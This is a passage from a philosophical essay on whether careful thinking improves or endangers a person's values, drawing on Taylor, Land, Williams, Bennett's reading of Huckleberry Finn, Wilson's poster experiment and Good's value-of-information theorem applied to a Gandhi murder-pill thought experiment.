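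Suppose each argument moves the nurse two points in its direction, unless she already leans the other way. If she leans towards strangers, she attributes the man's devotion to his wife to evolution and ignores Williams's argument. If she leans towards her family, she decides that distance does matter and ignores Singer's argument. She goes over both arguments repeatedly, in the same order each time.

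| Argument she hears first | Start | After both | After both again | After a third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Williams's | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a woman hears the same arguments from Singer and Williams in one of two orders. If she hears Singer's first, she ends up giving strangers as much weight as her brother. If she hears Williams's first, she always puts her brother first. In both cases she is equally well informed, her final view is consistent, and she endorses it however many times she goes back over the arguments. More thinking moves the two possible outcomes further apart. Swapping the order after the first round would not help, because she already leans one way and ignores the argument on the other side.

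Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium recommends judging an argument partly by whether its conclusion fits with everything else one thinks. That is a reply to the objection that she reasons badly and should give each argument the same weight whatever she currently thinks. If she did, the two arguments would cancel out and she would return to 5 in either order. The effect would also remain if she gave half weight to arguments against her leaning instead of ignoring them, though she would approach one end of the scale more slowly. She could hear both arguments before changing her mind at all, but no one can hear every argument about ethics before being moved by any of them.

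This case is invented and doesn't show how often real reflection works like this. Carlsmith takes seriously the hope that different ways of reflecting would lead a person to much the same values. Until someone tests this, a person's settling on a value after long thought is weak evidence that they would have reached it by reflecting differently.

### If there are facts about what to value

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and the foundations of ethics, describes one possibility in which there are facts about which preferences one should have. Species that build civilisations spanning galaxies tend to discover these facts, so most intelligent beings come to share similar preferences. If that is right, the nurse would be mistaken in at least one of the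 two cases, even if she could never find out which. The comparison with a watch would also work, because correcting her values would mean matching them to something independent of her. Taylor has said in a comment under her review that something like moral realism is probably true, but she doesn't use it to support her second step.

If moral facts are the standard, thinking improves people's values only if it tends to lead them towards those facts. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value, by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce. If that had little to do with the moral facts, people probably began with distorted values, and thinking might only make the distortions more consistent. Realists sometimes reply that a similar doubt applies to mathematics, and people still trust mathematical reasoning. That is a fair point, but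 mathematicians who disagree about a proof usually come to agree once they have checked it, while moral philosophers often continue to disagree after examining an argument.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes another objection from Street. Another community might use its word for "good" to pick out a different property from ours. Street holds that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes could determine whose use of the word is better. If so, a realist who says only that "good" refers to some real property hasn't shown that our values are better than theirs. Showing that would require facts about what everyone should care about, whichever word they use for it.

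Caring about such facts may also seem perverse, since someone who visits a friend in hospital because this is objectively valuable seems to care about the wrong thing. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* replies that, according to these facts, people should care directly about particular things, such as other persons, and not about value in the abstract. On this view, Gandhi could have excellent values without ever thinking about metaethics. If killing really is wrong and he already cares about people for their own sake, the realist has a reason to hope that thinking does not change him.

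### What anti-realists can say

Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, but they disagree about what moral judgments are. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Moral Anti-Realism*, a moral error theorist thinks moral judgments are meant to state truths but never do, much as an atheist thinks of religious claims. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgments don't state anything true or false. He thought saying that stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval.

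If "thought-over values are better" is a judgment of this kind, an error theorist must say it is not true. On Ayer's view, Taylor is expressing her approval of thinking, which would fit her remark that the claim is obvious "to me at least". The error theorist and Ayer can both still prefer thought-over values, but their reasons must come from what people already care about.

One way to do this is to compare what a person would value after reflecting in many different ways. Carlsmith expects that his possible idealised selves would disagree about a lot, but that hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Suppose the nurse also enjoys humiliating junior colleagues, and would give this up whichever arguments she heard first. She can then call the change an improvement by the standard of her own attitudes, without choosing one correct way to reflect. The same method doesn't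 settle the case of her brother and the strangers, because her conclusion there depends on the order in which she hears the arguments.

So Taylor's second step is true of some changes but unsupported for others. It is an objection to someone who protects a value they would give up after almost any kind of careful thought, but not to someone who protects a value they would keep or lose depending on the order in which they heard the arguments.

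Carlsmith goes further and argues that an idealised self has only the authority a person chooses to give it. One friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject this self, even if every kind of reflection would lead to it. What the friend would become is one more fact about the world, and he must still decide how to respond to it.

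Taylor says something similar in her comments. She recommends that people trust the values they would have on reflection more than their current ones, and thinks this follows from general reasons to hold beliefs rationally. But she describes it as "basically an option". Reasons to hold beliefs rationally apply to values only to the extent that values are like beliefs, and on the change reading, values are partly unlike beliefs.

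Wei Dai, a reader of Taylor's review, brought up people who decide that anti-realism is correct and keep their values. He considers them overconfident, and says only that they show we don't know whether thinking correctly about metaethics must change a person's values. Their values have now been thought over, even though they are the same as before.

Anti-realism alone does not give them a reason to keep those values, because if no fact makes the new values better, no fact makes the old ones better either. They can still say that they care about certain things and have learned nothing that makes them want to stop. This is a reasonable answer for someone whose values are already clear, but it is less useful to the nurse before she has heard either argument, because she cares about both her brother and strangers and still has to decide what to do with her savings.

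## Can thinking make values worse?

Some philosophers think reflection can damage people's values, even without brainwashing or obvious mistakes in reasoning. If so, Taylor's second step is false for some changes in values, and a person might have a good reason to protect a value by not thinking about it.

### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, discussed such *thick* ethical concepts, including cowardice, brutality and gratitude. These concepts give people reasons to act, but whether a concept applies depends on the facts. The philosopher A. W. Moore uses the example of infidelity in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*. Accusing a man of infidelity criticises him, but the accusation is mistaken if he never went back on any agreement.

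Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and never ask whether they should. Suppose the members are villagers who call young people "brazen" for staying seated when an elder comes in. A woman calls her nephew brazen, then takes it back when she learns that he has broken his leg. Williams thinks that villagers like her can have knowledge. When her nephew really is brazen, her belief that he is brazen is true, and she would have believed something else if the facts had been different.

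A visiting anthropologist could learn to predict when the villagers will call someone brazen, though she would have to understand why they care about it. She would not use the word herself because she does not share their attitude. Williams suggests that she can still agree that what the villagers say is true. He compares the word to a school's slang name for one of its buildings. An outsider can't properly use the name, but can still say that a pupil who used it to report where a friend was spoke truly.

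One day a villager asks whether elders deserve this treatment. Williams holds that such questions tend to drive thick concepts out of use. If the villagers stop using the concept of brazenness, they can no longer know that anybody is brazen. Their old beliefs have not become false, but they can't form beliefs of that kind any more. They may also stop caring whether young people stand up, so in this respect their values distinguish between fewer situations than before. They can ask whether staying seated is *right*, but Williams thinks the facts do not guide the use of such an abstract word as they guide the use of "brazen". He also sees no hope that people investigating what is right will converge on the truth as scientists do. The villagers have therefore lost some ethical knowledge without gaining any to replace it.

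One could object that the villagers never had ethical knowledge. Williams accepts something like this about magic. If the villagers say that a spell killed a cow, they are making a claim about causes, which can be false even if they followed all the local rules. Calling someone "brazen" may similarly imply that elders deserve deference, and that may be false too. Williams replies that the villagers could have had knowledge if their judgments were just part of how they lived. If they were instead trying to find out the truth about values, their judgments had implications they never considered, and they probably did not have knowledge. His argument is therefore most useful to people who already doubt that there are facts about how everyone should live.

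Even then, Williams doesn't conclude that people should stop thinking. He denies that having ethical knowledge is always the best ethical state. People who lose some of it may learn more about history and human nature, and may see through the myths that once made a social hierarchy look necessary. He thinks trying to suppress reflection to preserve traditional knowledge can only end in disaster, just as a woman whose children have disrupted her life can't get her old life back by killing them. A society can't deliberately return to an unreflective state, because some of its members will keep raising the questions.

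How bad the loss is depends on the concept. The villagers may be better off without "brazen", while people who could no longer recognise cruelty would have lost something important. The argument gives little reason to expect that loss, though, because people still use "cruel" after a great deal of moral philosophy.

### One thought too many

Deliberation might also spoil a commitment without changing anyone's mind. The philosopher Charles Fried imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. As Daniel Callcut explains, Fried wanted to show that the man could save his wife without being unfair. If no impartial reason favours either person, the man may act on his love. The stranger has no more cause for complaint than someone who loses a lottery, because the rescuer could just as easily have been the stranger's spouse.

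Williams thought this gave the man "one thought too many". The man's reasoning leads him to save his wife, as Williams thinks he should. But she might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife, without first checking whether he was allowed to.

Defenders of impartial morality, including Marcia Baron and Peter Railton, reply that the man need not think about morality while he is saving her. They require only that he would not save her if saving her were wrong. This seems a good reply for Taylor too, since the man could have reflected years earlier and need not do so again during the rescue.

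Callcut thinks some of the problem remains, and changes the example to show this. The man is now the ship's captain, and he can save either his wife or a large group of passengers to whom he has a duty. A husband who meets Baron's condition will let his wife drown. Callcut finds it neither realistic nor attractive to suppose that love extends only as far as morality permits.

So even well-timed reflection could make a man's devotion more conditional. His wife could reasonably think this a change for the worse, while the passengers' families would be grateful for it. The example makes it plausible that thinking can damage one good trait while improving another, but it doesn't show which matters more.

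### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy from Missouri who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck's conscience tells him that he is wronging Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He sets off to report Jim, but when two men searching for runaway slaves ask who is on the raft, he lies to protect Jim. Huck thinks he lied because he was weak.

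Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes a contest between sympathy and a bad morality. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he admits that he can't prove his own is better. Huck's sympathy wins. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS officers that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out, and praised them for going through with it.

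Huck's case challenges Taylor more directly than the drowning case does. Huck can state his moral principles and reason from them, but he can't justify his sympathy for Jim, which is clearly better than those principles. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), Bennett's view implies that someone who follows sympathy over morality is also acting irrationally, even if the result is good.

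The philosopher Nomy Arpaly agrees that Huck acts well but thinks he is more responsive to reasons than this suggests. As they travel together, Huck hears about Jim's hopes and fears and comes to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts it that way. Arpaly thinks Jim's humanity both moves Huck to help and makes helping right, so Huck deserves credit even though he believes he is doing wrong. James Montmarquet thinks Huck doesn't deserve praise, because Huck doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against Montmarquet. Whoever is right about praise, Arpaly's account suggests that Huck's sympathy is less a blind impulse than an accurate view of Jim that his principles leave out.

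Taylor could reply that Huck thinks too little. He applies the rules of a slaveholding society, and Bennett points out that Huck has never thought to question them. But more thinking might not have helped. Educated people in the slave states wrote long defences of slavery, and a cleverer Huck might have found one of their arguments convincing.

Huck does think for longer later in the novel. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and feels washed clean of sin. He keeps thinking, and remembers how Jim used to stand Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could sleep. He tears up the letter, although he expects to go to hell for it. Huck nearly sent Jim back to slavery when he reasoned from rules, and changed his mind when he thought about Jim himself, so whether he thinks too much or too little depends on what he is thinking about.

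Bennett suggests that people use their sympathies to check their principles, and change the principles if necessary. Huck never tries this, and it would require him to reflect more. Bennett does not recommend always following sympathy, since a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams should still let the doctor examine the child.

### Choosing a poster

Huck could easily have given reasons for turning Jim in, but he would have struggled to give one for helping him. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues thought people often have this problem on a smaller scale. When people explain why they like something, they mention whatever is easy to put into words, which may have little to do with why they like it.

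In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested this on 43 women at the University of Virginia. Each woman looked at two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. While the experimenter was out of the room, each woman then chose a poster to take home.

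Of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). When a researcher telephoned an average of 25 days later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The researchers measured satisfaction by combining answers to questions such as whether the poster was on the wall and how much money it would take to buy it back from them. On a scale where 0 was average, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored +0.26.

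In their written reasons, the women gave about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although almost nobody in the other group wanted one. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the women adopted the opinions their reasons implied, chose a poster accordingly, and returned to their usual taste once the poster was at home.

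The explanation doesn't fit all the results. Women who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as the other group, but on average they were less satisfied too. The numbers are small enough that this could be chance.

An earlier paper, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), reported that among 49 students rating strawberry jams, those who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts' ratings. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar result for students choosing courses. Disagreeing with an expert about jam is not obviously a mistake, so the poster experiment used people's own satisfaction instead. Wilson and Schooler worked on all three experiments, so the results do not confirm one another independently. Other researchers would have to repeat the poster experiment with many more people before anyone could be very confident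 in its result.

Even if the result is reliable, it is fairly limited evidence about values. The women were unhappy with their posters because their old taste came back. If giving reasons had changed their taste permanently, they might have kept enjoying the cat, but their satisfaction would not have shown whether the new taste was better. The experiment is evidence against making a lasting choice based on a temporary change of mind. People could avoid such choices by waiting a few weeks.

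The effect also seemed to be concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. In that group, those who gave reasons scored −0.54 for satisfaction and the others scored +0.21. Among women with more art education, the scores were −0.02 and +0.14. People who know a subject well may be able to put more of what matters to them into words. Wilson and colleagues add that earlier studies found no such disruption when people concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them. They also think it could be useful to unsettle some feelings, such as racial prejudice, by examining the reasons for them.

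It is unclear whether longer thought would remove the problem. In a related study, asking people for reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as asking once.

### Finding reasons for what one wants

In the poster experiment, the women's reasons led them away from what they liked. People can also start with what they want and look for reasons afterwards. As a young man, Benjamin Franklin gave up eating animals and considered catching fish a kind of murder. On a voyage from Boston, the crew fried some cod, which smelled wonderful. Franklin remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of the cod, decided that if fish ate each other, he could eat them, and ate heartily. He later remarked that a reasonable creature can "find or make a reason for every thing one has a mind to do".

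Franklin had thought about his new opinion, but his argument for it was poor, because it would also have justified eating any sailor who had eaten cod. He would probably have noticed the flaw if he had not been hungry.

People can even defend choices they never made. Johansson et al. (2013) asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps and often endorsed the face they had rejected. When they saw the same pairs again, they were also more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. This shows that being able to explain a preference is weak evidence that one has examined it. But few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so the study doesn't show that someone could switch Gandhi's view of killing this way.

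A bad argument can mislead someone who has no wish to believe it. Suppose an argument works only if all ten of its steps are true. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who checks the steps one by one may find each convincing and give up a value they had much better reason to keep. A skilled speaker can make this worse by choosing which arguments the person hears.

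One remedy is to treat confidence in a value as evidence that an argument against it contains a mistake, even before finding the mistake. Rawls's method allows for this, since a firm judgment can count against a principle. But a confident slaveholder could use the same remedy against an argument for abolition. It works better alongside other checks, which also involve thinking. One is to ask whether the argument would also justify something absurd, as Franklin could have done. Another is to talk to the people who would suffer if its conclusion were wrong.

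### Keeping what is already valuable

G. A. Cohen, who raised the Mafia example against Korsgaard, gave a reason to resist even a change for the better. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. A person may value an old chapel as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. They may also value it for a personal connection, such as having married there. Cohen adds that people must accept some things as given, and should not try to shape everything to their wishes.

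The bias has limits. If the chapel has a value of 10 and a new building would have a value of 12, Cohen's conservative might keep the chapel. If the new building were a hospital with a value of 100, the same person could agree to demolish the chapel.

Critics explain such cases in other ways. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that if a thing's history can contribute to its value, many of these cases fit the view that people should bring about as much value as possible. The old chapel might then be worth 13. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to keep things on people's attachment to them and the pain of breaking that attachment.

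Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, consider whether the bias counts against using technology to enhance human beings. They conclude that it doesn't support a sweeping objection, though it may limit how people should go about enhancement. Something similar seems right about a person's own values. A man's love for his village's dialect might be good in itself, and worth keeping even if long reflection would replace it with a more impartial concern for all languages. The bias would not protect the resentment of green shoes, because there was nothing good in it to conserve. To know which of his values deserve protection, the man has to think about whether they are good.

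Many changes in values don't destroy anything. The woman who decided that good friends are candid still wanted to be a good friend. If Quigley is right about attachment, the reason to keep a value may disappear along with the attachment to it. There may be no painful break if thinking gradually makes the man less attached to the dialect.

Cohen also does not dispute Taylor's second step, but grants that the new value would be better and denies only that this is always enough reason to adopt it. This is a more promising defence of refusing to change than insisting that one's present values are the best available, but it applies only to values that are already good.

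### What counts as thinking well

These critics all reached their views by reflection, but this does not prove Land's point that anyone who thinks about whether to think has already settled the question. People can discover by thinking that some kinds of thinking do harm. For example, a woman who reads about the poster experiment can sensibly decide to choose her next poster by eye. The critics would undermine themselves only if they claimed that reflection always makes values worse, since they would then have no reason to trust their own reflections. None of them claims this. Wilson and colleagues recommend introspection in moderation, and Williams wants to pass on the practice of free inquiry to later generations.

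Taylor could say that whenever thinking makes someone's values worse, they thought too little or badly. She could say that Huck should have questioned the rules and Franklin should have tested his argument. This is often true, but if she says it about every bad result, her second step becomes true by definition, and no one can use it to predict what thinking will do. To avoid this, she would need to say in advance which ways of thinking improve values.

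The examples suggest a few candidates, such as remembering the people a decision affects and waiting before acting on a new conclusion. A person can be very good at constructing arguments but poor at either of these. Land's pill would make Gandhi more intelligent, but Gandhi doesn't know whether it would make him better at remembering Jim.

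## Is it reasonable to avoid thinking in order to keep one's values?

Gandhi can't tell in advance whether Land's pill would make him better at noticing what matters, so refusing it might seem sensible. Land thinks a refusal would be confused. He claims that nobody can consider whether to think without already thinking, that refusing to think undermines itself, and that people who refuse will lose to people who don't. Each claim needs its own argument. Even if all three are true, Gandhi still has to ask whether taking the pill would serve what he cares about now.

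### Thinking about whether to think

Considering whether to think involves thinking, but it is hard to conclude from this what anyone should do. Philosophers have argued about a similar inference since the 1990s. Korsgaard and Velleman are *constitutivists*, who try to derive norms for action from what it takes to be an agent. Korsgaard thinks that people make themselves into unified agents by acting, and Velleman thinks that whenever people act, they aim partly to do something that makes sense to them. If every agent has such an aim, and nobody can avoid being an agent, then the standards that come with the aim apply to everyone, whatever else they want.

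Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replied that being an agent might be optional, as playing chess is. The rules of chess bind people only if they have a reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the aim that constitutivists attribute to agents. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can answer that it is perfectly happy without actions and ask why it should want any.

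Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, defends the constitutivists by contrasting agency with chess. People can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is part of what agents do. A shmagent who didn't care about reasons therefore couldn't raise the challenge, though it could recite the words as a trained parrot might.

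Thinking has the same feature, since asking whether to think is itself thinking. But Ferrero accepts that someone can decide for good reasons to suspend or end their agency, by falling asleep or even ending their life, and that this person acts as an agent until the decision takes effect. He also warns that people who reflect on agency may not end up endorsing it.

Someone who asks whether to keep thinking should answer that question well, but this doesn't commit her to thinking about everything for as long as she can. A mathematician who wonders at midnight whether to go on with a proof has to think for a moment, and can then sensibly go to bed. People can also decide whether to think about a subject without going into it. An altruist deciding whether to read a novel that turns its readers into egoists can consider what happened to other readers without opening the book.

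Land could answer that she should also ask whether she has thought enough, and then whether she has thought enough about that. But anyone who met this demand would have to keep thinking forever. Everyone, including people with the will-to-think, stops at some point without having examined whether it was the right point to stop.

Land's claim has more force against someone who gives up thinking altogether than against Gandhi, who can refuse the pill and still make plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends the norms of planning by pointing out how much people would lose by abandoning them, including the ability to govern their own lives over time and to act together. Someone who never thought would lose all of this.

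Even if people couldn't help wanting to think, it wouldn't follow that they should want to. In a later paper, Enoch called himself a grudging patriot. He considers patriotism unjustified, but the national anthem moves him and he cares how his country's tennis team does. He has tried to stop and failed, but whether he ought to care is still an open question.

### Does refusing to think undermine itself?

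Land says that "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself". People who argue for refusing to think have to think to make their case. If they offer no argument, they can't answer anyone who asks why they refuse.

A man who gives his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking also uses his judgment to limit what his judgment can do later. He doesn't contradict himself, because he expects to judge worse after drinking. Gandhi's case is harder, since he expects the pill to make him more intelligent. But a woman can believe that a barrister is much cleverer than she is and still refuse to give him her case because he might go over to the other side. She would contradict herself only if she thought cleverness guaranteed loyalty, and Gandhi would only if he already believed that greater intelligence leads to better values. That belief is close to Taylor's second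 step, so Land can't use the supposed contradiction to support that step.

Some refusals to think are flawed. In 1973 the philosopher Gilbert Harman published a puzzle that he credited to Saul Kripke. If Gandhi knows that killing is wrong, he also knows that any argument to the contrary is misleading, so it seems he may decide now to ignore all such arguments. Harman replied that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Once Gandhi has heard a strong argument, he may no longer know that killing is wrong, and so may no longer know that the argument is misleading.

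Harman's reply doesn't help against someone who arranges never to hear the argument. But that person can't claim much support for their values from having faced every objection. If Gandhi says he refuses the pill because his values would survive any amount of thought, his refusal is hard to understand, since he would have nothing to fear from taking it. He would do better to admit that his values might not survive, and say he wants to protect people from a very intelligent man who might kill them. If that man did kill them, they would be dead whether or not he had arguments for doing so.

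### Who is going to win?

Taylor partly agrees with Land's third claim, which is a prediction. She expects people who refuse to think to be at a disadvantage in the long run, since thought is useful in a conflict. But she thinks people with the will-to-think may be less ready for combat, because they tend to doubt the ordinary distinction between themselves and others, and to avoid attacking anyone without strong evidence that the other side doesn't think. She believes enough thought would overcome these weaknesses, though there might be "a hump in the middle", where people think enough to hesitate but not enough to win.

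Land's own writing gives another reason for doubt. He has argued that modern cities attract talented people, who then have few children. If so, communities that discourage awkward questions and raise large families could outnumber the thinkers for a long time. He also discusses replacing humans with machines as a way out, but the people who did the thinking would gain little from that.

Land needs a further premise to get from who wins to whose values are better. The premise he offers is that everything people value came from natural selection, and that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating things that were useful for something else. On this view, nobody has a standard outside the contest for criticising its results.

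This premise is about where values came from, not what people should value next. Parents may love their children because ancestors who loved theirs left more descendants, but that doesn't mean parents should give up this love if indifferent parents begin to leave more. A reader sympathetic to Land suggested that we should be glad early humans did not hold back the changes that led to us. No doubt we are, but we are judging by the values those changes gave us, just as the converted egoist judges by her new values when she is glad she read the novel.

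The prediction does matter to Gandhi in another way. If violent people will defeat him because he refuses to think, more people may die, so his horror of killing gives him a reason to think. That reason disappears if he can win only by ceasing to care about killing, because his victory would then bring peace no closer.

### What present values recommend

Land also argues that a superior mind would solve any problem better, so anyone who wants anything should want more intelligence first. Gandhi can assess this argument by his present values. For an ideally rational agent, whose values never change, a theorem supports the argument.

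The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Suppose that such an agent can learn something at no cost before choosing among the same options, and that it will revise its probabilities correctly. Then its expected utility is never lower if it learns first. The two quantities are:

choosing now: the highest value, over actions *a*, of Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

learning first: Σ P(*e*) × [the highest value, over actions *a*, of Σ P(*w* given *e*) × U(*a*, *w*)]

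Here *e* is whatever the agent might learn. The agent could ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, which has the same expected utility as choosing now. If it picks the best action for each possible *e*, its expected utility is at least as high. Learning makes no difference if the same action would be best whatever it learned.

Suppose the altruist has money for one of two projects. Project A is a clinic that will save ten people if the local government cooperates and nobody if it doesn't. The probability that it cooperates is 0.6. Project B is a supply of vaccines that will certainly save four people. She can choose now, or first find out from an accurate report whether the government will cooperate.

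| What she does | Government cooperates (60%) | It does not (40%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the clinic without reading | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Funds the vaccines without reading | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reads, then chooses | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |

Without the report, she should fund the clinic and expect to save 6 people. If she reads it, she expects to save 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 people, which is 1.6 more.

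The theorem assumes that learning does not change her values. Suppose instead that reading will turn her into an egoist with probability *q*, whatever the report states, and that as an egoist she will keep the money, a choice worth 0 by her present values. The expected value of reading is now (1 − *q*) × 7.6, which is greater than 6 only if *q* is below 1.6 ÷ 7.6, or about 21%. By her present values, she should read if *q* is below that threshold and not read if it is above, even though the report is free and accurate.

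The limit depends heavily on what the changed self would do. If the changed self's choice is worth *x* by her present values, reading is worth (1 − *q*) × 7.6 + *q* × *x*:

| Worth of the changed self's choice (*x*) | Reading pays if the chance of change is below |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 0 | 21% |
| −40 | 3.4% |

The last row is closest to Gandhi's fear, because a changed Gandhi might do active harm. The pill would also make both versions of him more capable. If it doubles both the 7.6 and the −40, the limit rises from 3.4% to 9.7%. But the limit stays below 16% however large the multiplier, because the possible harm grows along with the possible good. More intelligence is therefore a reason to take the pill only if he is fairly confident that he would use it well.

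Taylor says that she would take Land's pill, perhaps because of her values. When she and her friends played a game of guessing one another's highest value, common guesses included "my family", but a friend guessed that hers was computer science, and she did not object. Because she cares so much about thinking, a changed self who thinks a great deal may still do much that she values now. She and Gandhi could agree on how likely their values are to change and still reasonably make different choices.

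The calculation also treats every change as a loss. On the discovery reading of value change, some changes are corrections, after which the altruist would choose better by the values she had all along. If half of her possible changes were corrections, and she still saved 7.6 people on average after them, the limit of 21% would double to 42%. So before she can use the calculation, she has to judge which changes would be corrections, and an egoist and an altruist may judge this differently.

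Most thinking probably stays well below limits of this kind. For example, nothing suggests that the students who changed their minds about factory-farmed meat stopped caring about most of what they cared about before. A person who avoids all serious reflection to protect their values is likely to give up a lot of useful knowledge to avoid a small risk. Avoiding reflection is more reasonable when someone can foresee a particular change, has good reason to think it would be bad, and would learn little else.

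Some reasons to avoid information have nothing to do with changing values. Someone at risk of an incurable inherited disease may refuse a test because the knowledge itself would be painful. A negotiator may prefer not to know the worst terms her client would accept, so that nobody can get them out of her. Good's theorem doesn't cover either case, since the knowledge would be painful in the first and would change what other people do in the second.

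### When someone can't value the outcome beforehand

To use these tables, Gandhi has to put a value on what he would do after the change. The American philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argued that people often can't do this. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but a human can't know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would also change the person's desires. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar. Parents learn what it is like only by having one, and they may come to want very different things.

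If a couple wants to decide whether to have children by how good life as parents would feel to them, they lack information they need. They can ask other parents, but those parents judge by values that parenthood gave them. The vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence for the same reason.

Gandhi's problem is only partly like this. He cares whether people die, and he can judge a world with more killing without knowing what it would be like to be the killer. So he can put a value on many of the possible results, but he has little idea how likely each one is. He may also be unable to imagine what being more intelligent is like, but that matters less to someone whose main concern is other people.

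Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to find out who they would become. This describes the will-to-think rather well. Taylor may want to find out for its own sake. But Paul's suggestion also allows Gandhi to decline, since some people don't want to find out if it means losing their current values, and it gives Land no reason to call them irrational.

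Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people making decisions give some weight to the values of their past and future selves, as well as to their present values. Suppose the altruist's egoist self would value keeping the money as much as she now values saving ten lives. If she gives both selves equal weight, keeping the money is worth (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5, and the limit rises from 21% to about 62%.

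Giving weight to a future self's wishes seems reasonable for someone who expects to grow fond of quiet evenings. It is less attractive when those wishes come from brainwashing, because almost any pill would then be worth taking if it made a person easy enough to please. She can avoid this by giving less weight to future selves whose values seem alien or appalling to her, but then her decision depends largely on her present values.

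### Looking for safer ways to think

Land says Gandhi can only take the pill or refuse it. Wei Dai objected that this is plainly false. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could study metaethics first, to better understand what it means to preserve or subvert a value. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions before reflecting on what he wants.

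Taylor replied that these alternatives involve the same risk, because in practice thinking a lot about metaethics will change a person's values too.

If she is right, every option involving much thought carries some risk. But Dai's objection requires only that some options are safer than others. The altruist should refuse to read if the chance of conversion is 40%, but should read if it is 5%, because she can then expect to save 0.95 × 7.6 = 7.2 people. Dai's suggestions might also help her tell a correction from a loss, which would improve her estimates even if it made thinking no safer.

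Sometimes she can get the information without risking the gift. Before she reads, she could instruct her bank to fund the clinic if the report is favourable and the vaccines if it isn't. She would then save 7.6 people on average, even if she became an egoist while reading. This works because she knows which answers are possible and what she wants to do about each. Gandhi can't give such instructions before he studies metaethics, because he doesn't know what he will conclude or which of his plans it will affect.

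Small risks can also add up. If each of five courses of study has a 5% chance of converting the altruist, the chance that at least one will convert her is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That is slightly more than she should accept for the sake of the report alone. She might accept it if each course had other benefits, but she should weigh the whole series before starting the first course.

The series is harder to manage if her values change a little each time. In a 2012 essay, the writer Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very peaceful, so he accepts. He gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, but a slightly less peaceful Gandhi decides about the sixth. Alexander suggests Gandhi commit himself in advance, for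 instance by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes another pill.

A fixed limit suits these pills because each one only makes Gandhi more willing to kill. But reflection can also improve him, and a limit set before he starts might stop him just before a change he would have been right to welcome. He could instead limit his conduct. For example, he could think about whatever he likes but promise his friends not to act on any argument for killing until they have had a year to look for a mistake. He might break the promise if his values changed enough, but it would still protect people from an argument that fooled him for a few months.

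## Are there values that thinking leaves unchanged?

In her third step, Taylor treats the claim that one has values thinking does not change as the main way to resist her argument. For example, if thinking could never change Gandhi's horror of killing, he would not need to promise his friends anything. In her fourth step, she replies that such values can only be about things the unthinking mind can represent. That reply works only against values that are both stable and never thought about, so we need to know whether people have any. Surveys in which people give the same answers for years don't settle this, because some of those people may have thought hard about the questions and others not at all.

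### Innate drives

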